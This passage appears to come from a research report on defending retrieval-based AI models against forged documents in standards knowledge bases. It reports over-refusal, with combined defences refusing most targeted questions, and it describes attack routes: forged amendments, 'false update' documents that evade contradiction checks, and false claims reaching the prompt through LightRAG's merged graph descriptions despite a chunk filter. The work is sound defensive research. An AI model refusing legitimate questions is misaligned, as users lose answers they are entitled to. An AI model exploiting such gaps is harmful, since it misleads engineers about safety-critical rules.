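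Even a more precise inference check would have trouble with a forged source, because it can only establish that the cited text supports the answer. With the filter off, 115 wrong answers passed the check, and 110 of them cited a false passage that supported the answer.

Tests of every combination showed that the benefits are not additive. The filter raised the share of correct answers to targeted questions by 43.5 points on its own, but by only 14.8 points when the inference check was on, because that check withheld many answers the filter had made correct.

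### What a zero attack success rate can hide

Ranked by attack success alone, the full set of defences looks perfect. Yet it answered fewer targeted questions correctly than the undefended assistant. Every response falls into one of four groups:

$$c+r+a+w=1$$

Here c is the share of correct answers, r the share of refusals, a the share of successful attacks and w the share of answers that are wrong or incomplete in some other way. For two of the combinations, the shares are:

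- Filter alone: 0.856 + 0 + 0.023 + 0.120 ≈ 1
- All three: 0.167 + 0.796 + 0 + 0.037 = 1

An attack success rate measures only a, so an assistant that refused every question (r = 1, a = 0) would pass any security test based on that rate alone. The rate also leaves out damage in w. Without any defence, about 52% of answers to targeted questions contained none of the required values, but only 15.7% of answers to those questions counted as successful attacks.

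A security test should therefore also report refusals and correct answers, for both targeted and ordinary questions. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) measures how many ordinary questions a defended system still answers, but some of those answers may be wrong.

A defence can also cause the error it is meant to prevent. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without false passages, and with and without a defence. The defences stopped some attacks but in other cases led the model to give the attacker's answer. The criterion used partly determined which defence ranked best.

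### A genuine amendment missing from the manifest

A provenance filter can't distinguish a forged amendment from a genuine one that nobody has approved yet. To measure the harm this causes, He added a real 2026 amendment to Approved Document B and wrote 20 questions that depend on it.

| Amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the knowledge base | 3 of 20 |
| Indexed but missing from the manifest | 17 of 20 |
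| Indexed and in the manifest | 16 of 20 |

Leaving the amendment out of the manifest apparently made no difference, but only because the filter had a gap. During indexing, LightRAG's language model writes descriptions of the entities and relations it finds, and merges descriptions from several documents. The merged text does not record which document each statement came from. The filter examines only chunks, so these descriptions reach the model that writes the answer without any check of their origin.

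Sixteen of the 20 questions allowed a direct test because the amendment used distinctive wording. When the amendment was missing from the manifest, that wording reached the model through graph descriptions for 14 of the 16 and never through a chunk.

False text reached the prompt by the same route. In the main experiment, the filter kept all the attacker's chunks out of the prompt, but a few attacks still succeeded. In two such cases examined in detail from a later run, the false claim was in the graph descriptions both times.

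Operators can close this gap by keeping unapproved documents out of the index. A genuine amendment would then have no effect until somebody approved it, and accuracy on questions like these 20 would probably fall to the level in the first row. A company that does this therefore has to approve genuine amendments quickly.

### Version errors without an attacker

The assistant also confused versions when nobody had added anything false. On 12 September 2026, 18 days before new amendments to the Approved Documents took effect, He asked 12 questions about versions. The main knowledge base didn't contain these amendments, but two larger ones, with 70 and 192 documents, did.

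Two questions tested whether the assistant attributed a requirement to the document that governs it. It failed both with all three knowledge bases. In one case, it attributed a 7.5-metre limit to the 2019 edition, which contains the same number, instead of the 2026 table that replaces it.

Five questions tested whether the assistant presented future rules as current. With each of the larger knowledge bases, it did so once, stating the 2026 rule for blocks with a storey 18 metres or higher without saying when the rule would start. With the largest knowledge base, it also cited the 2026 document.

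When asked directly whether a particular provision was in force, the assistant answered correctly with both larger knowledge bases. It could evidently use the dates, but it left them out when the question was about something else. Twelve questions are too few to show how often this happens. But users who ask for a requirement rarely ask whether it is in force yet, so answers should include the start date by default.

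### False updates that avoid contradiction

Programs that detect and resolve contradictions are an obvious defence against false documents. *PURPOSE* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such programs against false updates, which are documents that describe the old answer as once correct but report a later change that never happened. A genuine amendment makes the same kind of claim, so a program can't tell the two apart from the wording alone.

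The researchers used three sets of 100 general questions and added one false document for each question. They compared their false updates with three earlier kinds of attack, which contradict the correct answer more openly. The false updates were the most successful in 35 of 45 combinations of model, question set and conflict-resolution method.

The table shows how often the false updates succeeded on Natural Questions, one of the sets. An update counts as successful if the answer supports the false claim or treats both claims as plausible. AstuteRAG reconciles the passages with what the model learned in training, FaithfulRAG uses that learned knowledge to check individual facts, and MADAM-RAG has several AI agents debate the evidence.

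| Model | Plain RAG | AstuteRAG | FaithfulRAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 61% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 11% | 76% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 32% | 78% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 71% | 81% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 60% | 19% | 79% | 26% |

AstuteRAG helped every model, but it helped Llama much less than GPT-5.2. FaithfulRAG offered almost no protection and made three models more vulnerable. MADAM-RAG's low rate with GPT-5.2 is misleading for the same reason as He's zeros. Even without an attack, MADAM-RAG with GPT-5.2 answered only 36% of the questions correctly, compared with 77% for plain RAG.

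AstuteRAG did well with GPT-5.2, but it relies partly on the model's memory, so it might reject a genuine recent amendment to a standard along with a forged one. Wang and colleagues didn't test it on genuine recent changes.

They conclude that checking for contradictions is necessary but not sufficient, and that a system should also check whether an update is traceable, verifiable and valid at the relevant time. Such checks are easier for standards than for general knowledge. Anyone can publish news about a company's new chief executive, but only the responsible standards body can amend its standard, and it normally lists the amendment in its catalogue.

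### Admitting amendments and showing where they come from

The best protection these studies support is control over what enters the knowledge base. He recommends that organisations admit documents, including official amendments, only through an authenticated and logged process, and let only a few people add them. This process has to run before indexing because of the gap in the graph. The experiments tested only a filter that ran after indexing, so running the process earlier is a sensible but untested inference from the results.

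A matching hash doesn't prove that a file is genuine. If an employee approves a forged PDF from an email, the filter will treat it as fully trusted from then on. Staff should download the amendment from the standards body or compare it with the official copy.

Replacement links need the same care. *Symposium* (2026) describes a record format for groups of AI research agents in which a new document must name the documents it replaces and explain how it replaces them. Publishers are meant to replace only their own documents, but the format doesn't require this. A knowledge base of standards should require it, and a person should approve exceptions, such as when responsibility for a standard moves to another body.

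The log should record who added each document and when. If a forgery gets in, the operator can then find the answers given since it was added and warn the people who received them. In a system like LightRAG, deleting the forged file's chunks may not be enough, because the file's claims may survive in merged descriptions. The operator may have to rebuild the graph from approved documents.

Having the genuine source in the knowledge base also helps. In an example from *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), the prompt falsely attributed a change in a customs code to a 2015 order. GPT-5 accepted this when it had no other source, but corrected it once a search supplied the real order from 2016. This is a single example, and the correction depended on a real document being available. If someone invents an amendment, there is no genuine version to contradict it, and the only clue may be that the publisher's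 catalogue doesn't list it.

For that reason, answers should state the document, the edition and the date it took effect, so that readers can look them up. If an assistant says that the heater limit is now 0.9 mA under "H:2025, Amendment 1, in force from 1 December 2026", an engineer can search the catalogue for Amendment 1 and discover that it doesn't exist. A program can do the same lookup before showing the answer. Including these details doesn't make an answer true, since all 18 answers about the forged building amendments also named a 2026 amendment.

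He also recommends that a competent person check safety-critical values against the governing document, because an answer's tone does not reveal whether it is wrong. In the test with ordinary false passages, accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers stated without hedging fell by only 4.3 points. The model's own confidence ratings were even less useful. On the questions under attack, only 11.9% of the answers it rated 5 out of 5 were correct.
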